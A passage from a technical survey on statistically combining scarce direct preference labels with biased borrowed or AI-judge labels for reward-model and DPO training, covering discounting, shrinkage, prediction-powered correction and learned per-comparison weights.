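where l = b/√V − 1.96, u = b/√V + 1.96, φ is the standard normal density, and q is the probability that the data pass the test, which equals the area under φ between l and u. The table gives the typical error in percentage points with 50 direct labels, for this rule and two others. The power prior is worth 50 labels, and the mixture has the same settings as before.

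| True gap | Direct labels only | Test-then-pool | Fixed power prior | Robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 points | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 points | 6.9 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 15 points | 6.9 | 10.9 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| 20 points | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 9.7 |
| 30 points | 6.9 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 7.7 |

Testing first becomes harmful when the gap reaches about 6 points, and it does the most harm at around 15 points, or two standard errors. A gap of that size often passes the test, and the estimate then falls all the way back to 60%. The mixture prior has a milder form of the same problem. Weru and colleagues likewise found that errors peaked at moderate bias, where the borrowed data conflicted with the new data but still carried weight.

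The fixed discount, which ignores the disagreement, does better than both adaptive rules at 5, 10 and 15 points. It never gives the borrowed data more than half the weight, even when a biased source looks accurate in the sample by chance. However, its error grows without limit as the bias grows. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2022) describes a similar contrast in trials. Test-then-pool and priors built from several earlier trials can raise the false-positive rate only by a limited amount, while under other methods the rate approaches 100% as the groups diverge.

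Raising the significance level to 10% makes the test reject borrowing more often, which lowers the error at a 15-point gap from 10.9 to 9.6 points but raises the error with no gap from 3.7 to 4.6. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at every bias, test-then-pool does worse than the better of always borrowing and never borrowing. But the developer doesn't know which of those is better, so the rule can still be worth using to protect against a very large bias.

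Outside knowledge of the bias helps more. In one simulated trial, Weru and colleagues compared borrowing with a test that had the same false-positive rate but used no outside data. Borrowing raised the chance of detecting a real effect by up to 9.8 percentage points when they could assume that the bias was no larger than 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome, but by at most 0.8 points when they could only assume that it was no larger than 0.5.

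### Borrowing for several preferences at once

The prospects improve when a developer estimates several preferences together, such as those for length, tone and formatting. Green and Strawderman (1991) applied the James–Stein idea with the borrowed values as the point to shrink toward. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, give the formula. For k preferences with the same sampling variance V, the weight on the direct estimates is

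1 − (k − 2)V / Σ(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)²,

or zero if this is negative. Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the direct and borrowed averages for preference i. Large gaps increase the sum, so the estimator borrows less.

With at least three preferences, the total expected squared error is lower than with direct labels alone, however biased the borrowed data are. This guarantee requires direct estimates that are unbiased, independent and normally distributed with a known variance. A multiplier other than k − 2 also works if it lies between 0 and 2(k − 2). Suppose a developer estimates ten preferences from 50 separate labels each. The typical error falls from 6.9 points to 2.5 if the borrowed rates are all correct, to 4.7 if they are all wrong by 5 points, and to 6.5 if they are all wrong by 15.

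With ten preferences, the noise in the squared gaps partly averages out, so the estimator can roughly measure how biased the source is. With only one, the gap could be mostly chance. Accordingly, the guarantee holds for no range of multipliers when k is 1, because k − 2 is negative.

As with the James–Stein estimator, the guarantee covers only the total error across all preferences. Suppose the borrowed data is correct on nine preferences and 15 points off on the tenth. Because the gaps on the nine are small, the estimator borrows heavily. It pulls the tenth estimate an average of 8.2 points toward the wrong value, which is more than the typical error of the direct labels alone.

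When preferences have unequal numbers of labels, some are measured more precisely than others. In 2005, Green and co-authors gave a version for this case that keeps the guarantee for ordinary squared error, but it shrinks the most precisely measured preferences the most, which is the opposite of the credibility theory rule. In 2020, Rosenman and co-authors proposed two alternatives for combining experiments with observational data. One shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, and the other shrinks each in proportion to its sampling variance. Both choose the amount of shrinkage by minimising an unbiased estimate of the total error, and they were competitive with Green's estimators in simulations.

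The 2023 method assumes that the biases vary around zero with variance γ² and gives the direct estimate of each preference a weight of

(γ² + σ²/m) / (γ² + σ²/m + σ²/n).

One way to estimate γ² is to average the squared gaps between direct and borrowed values and subtract both sampling variances. This average includes any bias that all the borrowed sources share. The method then also shrinks every result toward zero. In simulations based on the Women's Health Initiative, a large study of hormone therapy, this extra shrinkage reduced the error considerably in some settings. For preferences expressed as log-odds, zero means indifference, so the extra shrinkage would help most if the target had no strong view on most features.

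### Estimating the bias of every source

A developer with many borrowed sources but only one quantity to estimate might try to measure each source's bias and put the results into the formula for the best weights. Zhang and colleagues call this flexible method, whose error formula appeared earlier, the plug-in approach. They use one part of the data to estimate each source's bias as the gap between its average and the direct average, and the rest for the final estimate.

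When there are many varied sources, the weights overfit because the formula settles on the combination that reproduces the direct average in the first part of the data. Suppose the sources' rates range from 50% to 70%, the target's true rate is 60%, and the first few direct labels happen to average 66%. The formula will give the most weight to a mixture of sources near 66%, so the borrowed data repeats the sampling error it was supposed to reduce.

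Their first remedy replaces the separate bias estimates with a single pooled estimate that gives more weight to the more precise sources. The sources' relative weights then depend only on their precision, so they can't adapt to the noise in the direct average. The pooled estimate also can no longer offset sources that are too high against sources that are too low. Their other remedy applies a test-then-pool rule to the combined sources.

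Zhang and colleagues compared the plug-in, pooled and tested methods in simulations with 100 direct observations and up to 80 past experiments. When the average bias was small, the plug-in method did best with similar sources and the pooled method did better with varied ones. When the average bias was large, both did much worse than using no borrowed data, while the tested method stayed close to the direct estimate. They therefore recommend testing when the average bias is large.

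This advice is of limited use because the developer would have to know the size of the bias in advance. The simulations also left out the hardest cases. They tested average biases of about 0.2 and 6 standard errors of the direct estimate, and a bias of 6 standard errors is easy to detect. At a bias of two standard errors, the paper's formula gives the tested version nearly twice the squared error of using the direct data alone.

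In *When to Transfer*, Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025) estimate how much a batch of borrowed examples would reduce a linear model's prediction error on the target. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the most promising batch and updates the model until the estimated gain, minus a small allowance for uncertainty, is no longer positive. In simulations with 50 coefficients, the method reduced the error when direct data was scarce and the source was similar, and it stopped borrowing when the source was too different. On two real datasets, most of the methods they compared, including theirs, performed about the same as training on the target alone, and the main benefit was avoiding the damage from pooling.

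The method typically needs about 50 extra examples from the target, which could double the labelling cost for a target with 50 labels. To limit the risk of harmful borrowing to 5%, the theoretical rule requires the estimated gain to exceed 4.4 times its standard deviation. The experiments used a multiplier of 0.01 instead, so almost any batch with a positive estimate passed.

### Choosing a discount for a reward model

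The experiments in this section used clinical trials, simulated business experiments and linear prediction tasks, not reward models. The most similar method already tried on reward models is Raj's shrinkage of individual raters' lines, but it borrows from many raters rather than from one suspect source.

The fixed power prior would be the easiest to apply to a reward model, since a developer only has to multiply the loss on the borrowed data by a₀. Jain and colleagues tested such weights on classifiers. The commensurate prior and the batch selection method could work on a reward model's final layer if the rest of the network stays frozen, because that layer is linear. A developer can apply test-then-pool and the Green–Strawderman estimator to measured preference rates without changing the network, but would still have to turn the results into training weights.

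One objection to all these rules is that the discount is itself a guess. Replacing a fixed a₀ with a prior on a₀ still requires a guess about the prior, as the uniform prior showed. Defenders reply that people can at least inspect the guess. Alt and colleagues advise trying several values of a₀ and checking how much the conclusion changes. The guessed quantities also have meanings that people can debate before seeing the data, such as a number of labels or the probability that the source is relevant. Leaving the discount out is also a choice of a₀, because ignoring the borrowed data sets it to 0 and pooling sets it to 1.

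Another reply is to ask how heavily the borrowed data would have to be discounted to change the decision. Weru and colleagues cite a tipping-point analysis of the smallest weight on adult data at which a treatment's benefit in adolescents became convincing. A developer could do the same. For example, a developer might plan to switch a product to concise answers if the target prefers them more than 65% of the time, and the target chose them in 36 of 50 comparisons. The combined estimate stays above 65% as long as the borrowed data counts for fewer than 70 direct labels. A very large source counts for 70 labels if its bias is about 6 points, so the developer only has to judge whether the source's bias is likely to be smaller than that.

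## Using direct labels to correct the borrowed ones

Discounting borrowed labels reduces their weight but doesn't correct them. When the labels come from an AI judge, a developer can also have the judge label comparisons that the target has already answered, measure its average error on them, and subtract that error.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 comparisons and picks the concise answer in 75% of them. The target labels 100 of these comparisons, drawn at random, and picks the concise answer 62 times. On the same 100, the judge picked it 78 times, so its rate was 16 points too high. Subtracting 16 points from 75% gives an estimate of 59% for the target's rate on all 10,000.

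The corrected estimate is below the target's own 62% because the judge picked the concise answer more often in the random sample than in the whole pool. This suggests that the sample contained slightly too many comparisons with an attractive concise answer.

Let X̄ be the target's average over its n labels, Ȳ the judge's average over all m comparisons, and Ȳₙ the judge's average over the n shared ones. The corrected estimate is

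Ȳ − (Ȳₙ − X̄).

If the sample is random, Ȳ and Ȳₙ have the same expected value, so they cancel on average no matter how biased the judge is. This removes the systematic bias b, which limits the value of discounted data.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trace this idea to survey sampling in the 1970s. Machine learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference (PPI), after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and co-authors. If the judge's average comes from a separate pool of m comparisons, the variance according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) is

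σ_J²/m + σ_d²/n,

where σ_J² is the variance of one judge label and σ_d² is the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the target's. With a large pool, only σ_d²/n remains.

For yes-or-no labels, the difference is zero when the judge and the direct label agree and 1 or −1 when they disagree, so σ_d² is the disagreement rate minus b². A direct label has a variance of at most 0.25. If the judge has no average bias and disagrees with the target on 20% of comparisons, σ_d² is 0.20 and the correction helps. At 30% disagreement, σ_d² is 0.30, which exceeds that maximum, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

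### Tuning the correction

In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic solve this problem with a multiplier λ on the judge's contribution. For an average, the estimate becomes

X̄ + λ(Ȳ − Ȳₙ).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain correction. The bracket averages zero, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the target's labels on the same comparison, the variance is

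σ²/n + (λ²σ_J² − 2λρσσ_J)(1/n − 1/m).

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = ρσ/σ_J. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) also notes this close link between the best λ and the correlation. Substituting it back leaves

σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/m].

With unlimited judge labels, the second term is zero, and n direct labels are as good as n/(1 − ρ²) direct labels used alone. The table shows the multiplier, 1/(1 − ρ²), for a judge and a target that each pick either option half the time. In that case ρ = 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which they agree.

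| Agreement | Correlation (ρ) | Multiplier, plain correction | Multiplier, tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.78 |

Below 75% agreement, the plain correction is worse than using no judge. Banerjee and colleagues checked an AI judge on helpfulness and found that it agreed with human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, which would give a tuned multiplier of about 1.3.

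In large samples, the tuned estimator is never worse than ignoring the judge. With few labels it can be worse, although *PPI++* presents it as never worse. For normally distributed labels, estimating λ from the same n labels multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). With ten labels, this increases the variance by 14%, so the judge helps only if ρ is above about 0.35.

Human inconsistency also limits ρ, because no judge can predict a person's random errors. ρ² can be at most the correlation between a person's answers when asked the same question twice. In the memory study, people who judged a pair again preferred the same response 68% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. At that level of consistency, even an ideal judge would multiply the effective number of labels by only 1.56.

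Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a different limit on using an AI judge to measure another model's accuracy in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025). If the judge is no more accurate than that model, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose the model and the judge each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and never get the same question wrong. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees, so it rejects 20% of the answers, and half of the rejected answers are correct. This gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a multiplier of 1.8. As both accuracies approach 100%, the multiplier approaches 2.

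The theorem is about accuracy, so it doesn't directly limit estimates of a target's taste. But doubling the value of direct labels would require a ρ of 0.71, or about 85% agreement, and the two human annotators in Banerjee et al.'s study agreed only 80% of the time.

### Correction compared with discounting

Discounting adds a fixed number of labels, at most σ²/b², while correction multiplies the labels the developer already has. The two are equally good when

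n = (σ²/b²) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ².

For σ² = 0.25, a bias of 10 points and ρ = 0.6, this is about 44. The table gives the effective number of labels, assuming unlimited judge labels and the best possible weight or λ.

| Direct labels (n) | Discounting | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 16 |
| 44 | 69 | 69 |
| 200 | 225 | 313 |
| 1,000 | 1,025 | 1,563 |

The break-even point falls from 178 labels to 11 as the bias rises from 5 points to 20. The comparison also makes discounting look better than it would be in practice, because setting the best discount requires knowing b, which a developer with 44 labels can measure only roughly. The correction requires an estimate of ρ, but a poor estimate reduces precision while adding little or no bias.

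Correction therefore suits groups and tasks with at least a few dozen direct labels, and does little for a single user with ten. A developer who also has data from other targets can combine it with credibility weighting by correcting the target's average first and then shrinking it toward the general mean. With K = 23, for example, a judge with a ρ of 0.6 makes 50 direct labels as precise as 78. Their weight rises from 0.68 to 0.77, and the effective number of labels rises from 73 to 101.

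### How many labels to collect, and which ones

A developer can also use the variance formula to decide how many human labels to buy. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from n*, the number of human labels a study would need without a judge, and calculates the smaller number that gives the same precision with a judge. If n* is 200, the judge labels 2,000 items and ρ² is 0.7, then 65 human labels are enough. More judge labels could reduce this only to n*(1 − ρ²), or 60.

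A ρ² of 0.7 is optimistic for preferences. With a ρ of 0.6, ρ² is 0.36 and the same study needs 133 human labels. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the 67 human labels saved would have cost about $90 to $100, and the 2,000 judge labels cost $20 to $40.

The plan depends on a pilot study to estimate ρ², and Kim warns that an overestimate leaves the main study too small. If the developer assumes a ρ² of 0.7 and collects 65 labels, but the true value is 0.36, the result is only as precise as one from 100 direct labels alone. Such mistakes are likely with small pilots. If 30 shared comparisons show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.79, which corresponds to a multiplier between 1.1 and 2.7.

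Kim also suggests collecting more human labels where the judge predicts them poorly. In an example with two equal groups of items and ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the cheapest plan uses 33 human labels in the first group and 61 in the second. The savings over sampling both groups at the same rate are modest, at 12.9% when the two values are 0.8 and 0.1 and just over 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

A developer may not need the correction if the judge's scores guide which items people label. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three preference datasets and 19 question-answering systems that already had complete human labels. The researchers sorted the items into ten bins by the judge's score, drew human labels from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged those labels. On the preference datasets, this reduced the mean squared error by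 7% to 38% compared with sampling without score bins. Adding the best possible linear correction then reduced the error by only another 1% to 5% across all the datasets.

The two methods overlap because they use the same information. The correction adjusts for a gap between the judge's average score in the sample and its average in the pool, and sampling by score prevents most of that gap from arising. Sampling by score is also simpler, since the developer doesn't have to estimate λ. But the developer must choose the sample after the judge has scored the pool, so this method can't improve labels that people have already provided.

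Moving labels toward the bins where the judge seemed uncertain was riskier. Liu and colleagues found that its effect on the error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase across the 19 systems. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its top bin, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five, but people had accepted only 77% of those answers.

These results are about estimating an average. A reward model also has to learn how preferences vary across prompts and answers, so a well-chosen human sample cannot simply replace thousands of judge labels in training.

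### Correcting a training loss

For a reward model, the average to correct is the training loss, which is averaged over comparisons. Two methods from 2026 correct this loss, both for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss and takes an answer's reward to be proportional to the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under a fixed reference model.

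The first method, DB-DPO by Xia and colleagues, minimises

The corrected loss is the average loss on the judge's labels minus the average of [loss on the judge's label − loss on the target's label] over the n shared comparisons.

With a random sample, the expected value equals the loss the developer would get if the target labelled everything. The same formula works for an ordinary reward model.

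When the judge and the target agree on a comparison, the correction is zero. When the target picks A and the judge picks B, the losses for their two labels differ by exactly Δ, the score of A minus the score of B. Each disagreement therefore pushes Δ toward the target's choice with constant strength, whereas the push from an ordinary label weakens as the model learns it.

The correction's constant force cancels the judge's bias on similar comparisons, but it is dangerous in a network that can memorise individual examples. Such a network can keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the score gaps on comparisons where the human label and the judge's disagreed. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) expresses the correction as a change to the labels. If people label a quarter of the pairs, a pair on which the human label is 1 and the judge's is 0 gets a label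 of 4, and the opposite disagreement gets −3. No probability can match either label, so the same problem arises. The paper's theory assumes that score gaps are bounded, so a developer should limit the gaps or stop training early.

The correction is attractive for reward models mainly because it treats each feature separately. In the earlier example with correctness and length, a tuned correction with an effective ρ of 0.6 for both features would reduce the variance of each direct estimate from 0.04 to about 0.026. The total error would be 0.051, lower than the 0.066 from the best single weight but higher than the 0.038 from ideal separate weights. Unlike those separate weights, the correction doesn't require the developer to know that the judge is biased about length.

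DB-DPO and Pham and colleagues' DeDPO both fix λ, the weight on the two judge terms, at 1 instead of tuning it. They therefore probably share the plain correction's weakness when the judge agrees poorly with the target. A developer could instead choose a λ between 0 and 1, as *PPI++* does for losses in general.

### DB-DPO with biased judges

Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO on writing positive film reviews, summarising posts and answering in dialogue. In the main tests, 20% of the comparisons had target labels and a judge labelled the rest. They gave each judge a different bias. The table shows win rates against the untrained model for reviews, and against answers from the dataset for the other two tasks.

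| Task | Judge's built-in bias | Naive mixing | DB-DPO | Target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | First-listed answer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Longer answer | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Answer its own model finds likelier | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO beat naive mixing on every task and closed 29% to 55% of the gap to training with target labels on every comparison. On summaries, it also beat naive mixing, 69.5% to 67.1%, when only 5% of the comparisons had target labels.

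But the target labels came from models, not people. A sentiment classifier labeled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the data for the other two tasks. The same models then scored the results. When GPT-6 Luna scored them instead, the gain shrank from 2.8 points to 2.2 on summaries and from 2.6 to 1.6 on dialogue. The margins of error are about 1 point for summaries and 2 for dialogue, and exclude variation between training runs.

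The experiment also lacks a comparison with training on the 20% of target labels alone. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. For estimating a simple average, a plain correction with such a judge would be worse than discarding the judge's labels. Training a language model is a different problem, but the results don't rule out the same outcome there. They show only that the correction is better than treating biased labels as true.

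A companion method, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. It estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's answers to a reference model's, then subtracts the judge's measured error. On summaries, DIPO had a higher win rate than its naive baseline with Haiku as the evaluator (69.8% compared with 65.6%), but a slightly lower one with GPT-6 Luna (67.0% compared with 67.7%). Xia and colleagues prove that a version of the estimator achieves the lowest possible variance for a fixed model with large samples. However, the proof requires the judge's predicted probabilities to converge to the true human ones, and such a judge would eventually have no bias to correct.

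### DeDPO with human labels

The evidence for DeDPO is stronger because it includes real human labels, although the models generate images instead of text. Pham and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of users' choices on an image-generation site. They kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, label the other 3,750. The table shows the results for the smaller of the two main image generators. PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward are models that predict which images people prefer, and the last column gives the share of prompts on which ImageReward ranked a method first.

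| Training labels | PickScore | HPSv3 | Ranked first by ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 4.99 | 16.0% |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, mixed | 21.71 | 5.07 | 19.4% |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, corrected | 21.91 | 5.19 | 22.4% |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 5.15 | 26.9% |

Naively mixing the synthetic labels with the human labels did worse on PickScore than using the human labels alone, but better on the other two measures. With the correction, adding the synthetic labels improved all three.

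The gains were smaller on a second dataset. Qwen2.5-VL agreed with the human labels 93% of the time there, compared with 83% on the first, so there was less error to correct. PickScore may also be too insensitive to show whether the gains were really smaller. Quadrupling the number of human labels on the second dataset left the smaller generator's score unchanged at 21.61.

A blind study with about 20 raters and 800 image pairs per comparison gives more direct evidence. Excluding ties, the raters preferred DeDPO's images to those from naive mixing 57.3% of the time for visual quality (95% interval 53.7% to 60.8%) and 54.1% of the time overall (50.4% to 57.7%). For following the prompt, they preferred DeDPO's images 53.4% of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance. Overall, the raters slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO, by 54.0% to 46.0%. The study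 did not include the model trained on 1,250 human labels alone, so it also doesn't show how much the synthetic labels added.

One robustness test shows how leaving λ at 1 can hurt performance. When the researchers flipped synthetic labels at random until only half were correct, DeDPO scored 21.65 on PickScore, better than naive mixing (21.56) but worse than human labels alone (21.76). Labels that are right half the time contain no information, and a tuned correction would have given them little weight. Pham and colleagues state that they do not guarantee the correction will never do harm in a finite sample.

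The researchers also enlarged the synthetic pool while keeping the 1,250 human labels. DeDPO's score rose slightly as the pool grew to 38,800 synthetic labels, but was lower at 98,800. The score for naive mixing peaked at 8,800 and then fell more sharply. The larger pools contained lower-quality pairs, and results from training entirely on human labels also got worse as the researchers added such pairs, so pool size alone does not explain the decline.

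The small gain is close to what the variance formula predicts. For a simple average with 83% agreement and λ = 1, the 1,250 human labels and 3,750 synthetic ones are equivalent to about 1,640 human labels. That number rises to about 1,810 with 38,800 synthetic labels, and to about 1,830 with 98,800. Most of the remaining error comes from the small number of human labels used to measure the judge's mistakes.

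### When the correction breaks down

The judge must not have learned from the labels that the developer uses to correct it. A judge that has memorised the target's 100 answers will match all of them, so its measured error will be zero even if it is badly wrong elsewhere. Pham and colleagues saw a mild version of this when the image generator supplied its own synthetic labels. The correction raised its PickScore by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for Qwen2.5-VL. A developer can avoid this by training the judge on half of the direct labels and correcting it with the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. For the same reason, the correction should exclude any example comparisons used in the judge's prompt.

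The direct labels must also cover the same kinds of answers as the judge's labels. DB-DPO adjusts for differences by weighting each human-labelled pair by how much more likely its answers are in the judge's data than in the human data, but uneven weights reduce precision. If half of the judge's pairs contain bulleted lists but only 10 of 100 human-labelled pairs do, those ten need a weight of 5 and the rest about 0.56. The 100 labels are then as precise as about 36 equally weighted ones. If none of the human-labelled pairs contains a list, weighting cannot reveal the judge's error on lists.

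In the summarisation test, estimated weights raised DB-DPO's win rate from 74.0% to 74.6%, a difference within the margin of error. For DIPO, Xia and colleagues kept every weight between 0.8 and 1.25, which limits the noise but also prevents the weights from correcting a large mismatch. Their theory covers only weights without such limits.

People must label a random sample of comparisons. This requirement is the easiest to violate, because it is tempting to ask the target only about comparisons on which the judge is unsure. The measured error then leaves out those where the judge is confidently wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates a website that ranks ten language models and chooses which two to compare based on earlier votes, with a reward model standing in for the human voters. Each interval should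 have contained the true difference between two models' scores 90% of the time. Under four rules for choosing pairs, the standard *PPI++* interval contained the worst-covered difference 0%, 0%, 17% and 86% of the time.

Weighting each vote by one divided by the probability of choosing that pair raised these figures to 87% or 88%. With the weights, adding the judge still reduced the mean squared error by 30% to 36% compared with votes alone. A developer can therefore ask about some comparisons more often than others, but must record the probabilities and keep them all above zero. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if the probability of asking people about a pair falls toward zero, no estimator with standard stability properties can learn that pair's win rate at the usual speed. This holds for any fixed judge, as long as the human choices are partly random.

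The guarantees also weaken as the human share falls. The main theorem for DeDPO bounds the squared error of the learned score gaps by a constant divided by m, the total number of pairs, apart from logarithmic factors. The constant grows with (m/n)², where n is the number of human-labeled pairs, so the bound is proportional to m/n², and dividing by m doesn't imply that a synthetic label is as useful as a human one. With 1,250 human labels, increasing the total from 5,000 pairs to 100,000 makes the bound 20 times larger, whereas doubling the human labels at a fixed m cuts it to a quarter. The actual error need not grow like this, and in the formula for a simple average it doesn't, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that more synthetic labels can make up for too few human ones.

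## Weighting and routing individual comparisons

An AI judge that favours long answers gives the correct label whenever the better answer is also the longer one. Giving all of the judge's labels the same reduced weight in the loss discounts these correct labels as much as the wrong ones. Weighting each comparison separately would let a developer keep the correct labels and drop the wrong ones, but the developer would need a way to tell them apart.

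Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, test the trained reward model on a small set of direct labels and raise or lower the weight of each borrowed comparison according to its effect on the test result. Unlike the correction in the previous section, their method doesn't need the target and the judge to label the same comparisons.

### Differentiating through training

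Let wᵢ be the weight on borrowed comparison i, and let θ(w) be the parameters that come out of training on the weighted loss Σwᵢ × lossᵢ. The method looks for weights of zero or more that minimise

L(θ(w)),

where L is the average loss on the direct labels. All weights start at 1. After training, the developer computes ∂L/∂wᵢ, the rate at which L would change if comparison i counted slightly more, and updates each weight:

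wᵢ ← max(0, wᵢ − η × ∂L/∂wᵢ).

Here η sets the size of the change. Researchers call the full set of these derivatives a metagradient.

The calculation is easiest to follow for a single training step. The step subtracts a small multiple ε of Σwᵢgᵢ from the parameters, where gᵢ is the gradient of comparison i's loss. If G is the gradient of L after the step, then

∂L/∂wᵢ = −ε × (G·gᵢ).

A comparison therefore gains weight if it pushes the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on the direct labels.

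Suppose a reward model scores answers on correctness and length, with both coefficients starting at zero. The direct labels would push the correctness coefficient up by 2 and the length coefficient down by 1. In one borrowed comparison, the labeller chose a correct answer that was one unit longer than the incorrect one. This comparison would push both coefficients up by 0.5, so the dot product of the two updates is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the comparison's weight rises. If the labeller had instead chosen an incorrect answer that was one unit longer than the correct one, the dot product would be −1.5, and the weight would fall three times as fast as it rises in the first case.

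Real training takes many steps, and each comparison also affects what the model learns from later ones. Driss and colleagues usually split a training run into ten segments, differentiated through each whole segment, and then updated the comparison weights. At the end of the run, they restarted from the original model with the new comparison weights, and they repeated this several times. Differentiating through only one step at a time, as some earlier methods did, worked much worse.

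### Results on Arena data

The borrowed data was 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. The main test targeted preferences about answers in mathematics, science and coding. Qualified annotators had labelled some of the target pairs, and others matched a correct solution with an incorrect one. Driss and colleagues used 6,796 pairs to set the weights and another 6,796 to test the result.

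With equal weights, the test loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that gives every answer a 50% chance. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557 and raised the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the preferred answers from 51.5% to 57.3%. That is a large improvement, but the reward model, which had only half a billion parameters, was still weak.

The main alternative is attribution-based selection, which estimates how much each training example helps on the target and keeps only the most helpful ones. In a separate comparison on the same data, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, while the best of three selection methods, TRAK, reached 0.619 by dropping a tenth of the data. When the three methods kept only the top 10% of examples, their losses rose to between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing. In 81% of the pairs kept by TracIn, one of the three,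 people had chosen the shorter answer, compared with 40% in the full dataset. The selection had introduced a length bias, which probably explains some of the high loss.

Learning a separate weight for every comparison has a practical drawback, because new comparisons arrive without weights. Driss and colleagues therefore also tested a version that predicts the weight from the text:

w = ln(1 + e^(a·φ + b)).

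The vector φ contains 4,608 numbers that a frozen language model computes from the prompt and the two answers. Training sets only the coefficients a and the constant b. This version did about as well as separate weights. A formula learned on 50,000 comparisons with the small model still helped when applied to the full Arena dataset and to reward models with up to 7 billion parameters. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) describes a simpler formula, a small network that turns a single preference score into a weight between 0 and 1. This network gives two comparisons with the same score the same weight, even if one is about code and the other about poetry.

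The method can also choose weights to optimise a goal other than the training loss. In one test, the goal was to rank language models in the same order as Arena's voters. Ordinary training of a reward model gave a rank correlation of 0.54, and training directly on a smooth version of the ranking goal gave 0.33. Ordinary training with weights chosen for the ranking goal gave 0.63.

### Mixing human and AI labels with weights

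Banerjee and colleagues found that mixing small amounts of human data with AI data did worse than using either source alone, but they did not weight the mixtures. Driss and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They had Gemini 3 Flash relabel Arena comparisons, and its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time. They then trained on 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels, or both. The target was a set of difficult, specialised questions that Arena had filtered from its data.

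Adding the Gemini labels to the human ones brought no improvement with equal weights, but with learned weights the mixture had the lowest loss of any condition, including weighted human labels alone. This is the most direct evidence so far that an AI source can be harmful or useless in an equally weighted mixture and still be worth including. However, the test set had only 547 pairs, so even a simple accuracy figure would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

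Driss and colleagues also tested the weights on bad data by adding 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users. This could raise the loss considerably when there were few genuine comparisons, but learned weights undid the harm in almost all cases. The weights on the bots' comparisons gradually fell during training, even though the method was not given labels for suspect comparisons.

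### Training on direct labels or holding them out

A developer can train on the direct labels or use them to set weights. Driss and colleagues compared three options: training on all the target pairs, using all of them to set weights, and holding out 250 to set weights while training on the rest. They used 33,000 Arena comparisons and between about 1,700 and 6,796 target pairs from the mathematics, science and coding set. Holding out 250 gave the lowest test loss at every number of target pairs they tried.

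Even at the smallest budget, 85% of the direct labels went into training, so the result supports adding learned weights to direct training, with a small share of the labels reserved for learning the weights. It is weaker evidence against fine-tuning, because the paper describes that alternative both as a second training stage on the target pairs and as ordinary training that includes them. The two could perform quite differently, since a second stage has its own learning rate and stopping time, which determine how close the model stays to what it learned from the borrowed data.

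### What weights can and cannot repair

Weights can correct a biased average. Suppose 60% of borrowed labels favour the concise answer, while the target favours it 75% of the time. Doubling the weight of the concise choices gives 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 75%. But the developer can estimate the target's rate only from the direct labels. If the first 50 direct labels happened to favour the concise answer 82% of the time, the best-fitting weights would reproduce 82%, and the borrowed data would have added nothing. Borrowing helps only if the direct labels reveal a pattern that carries over to other comparisons, such as a judge being unreliable about code.

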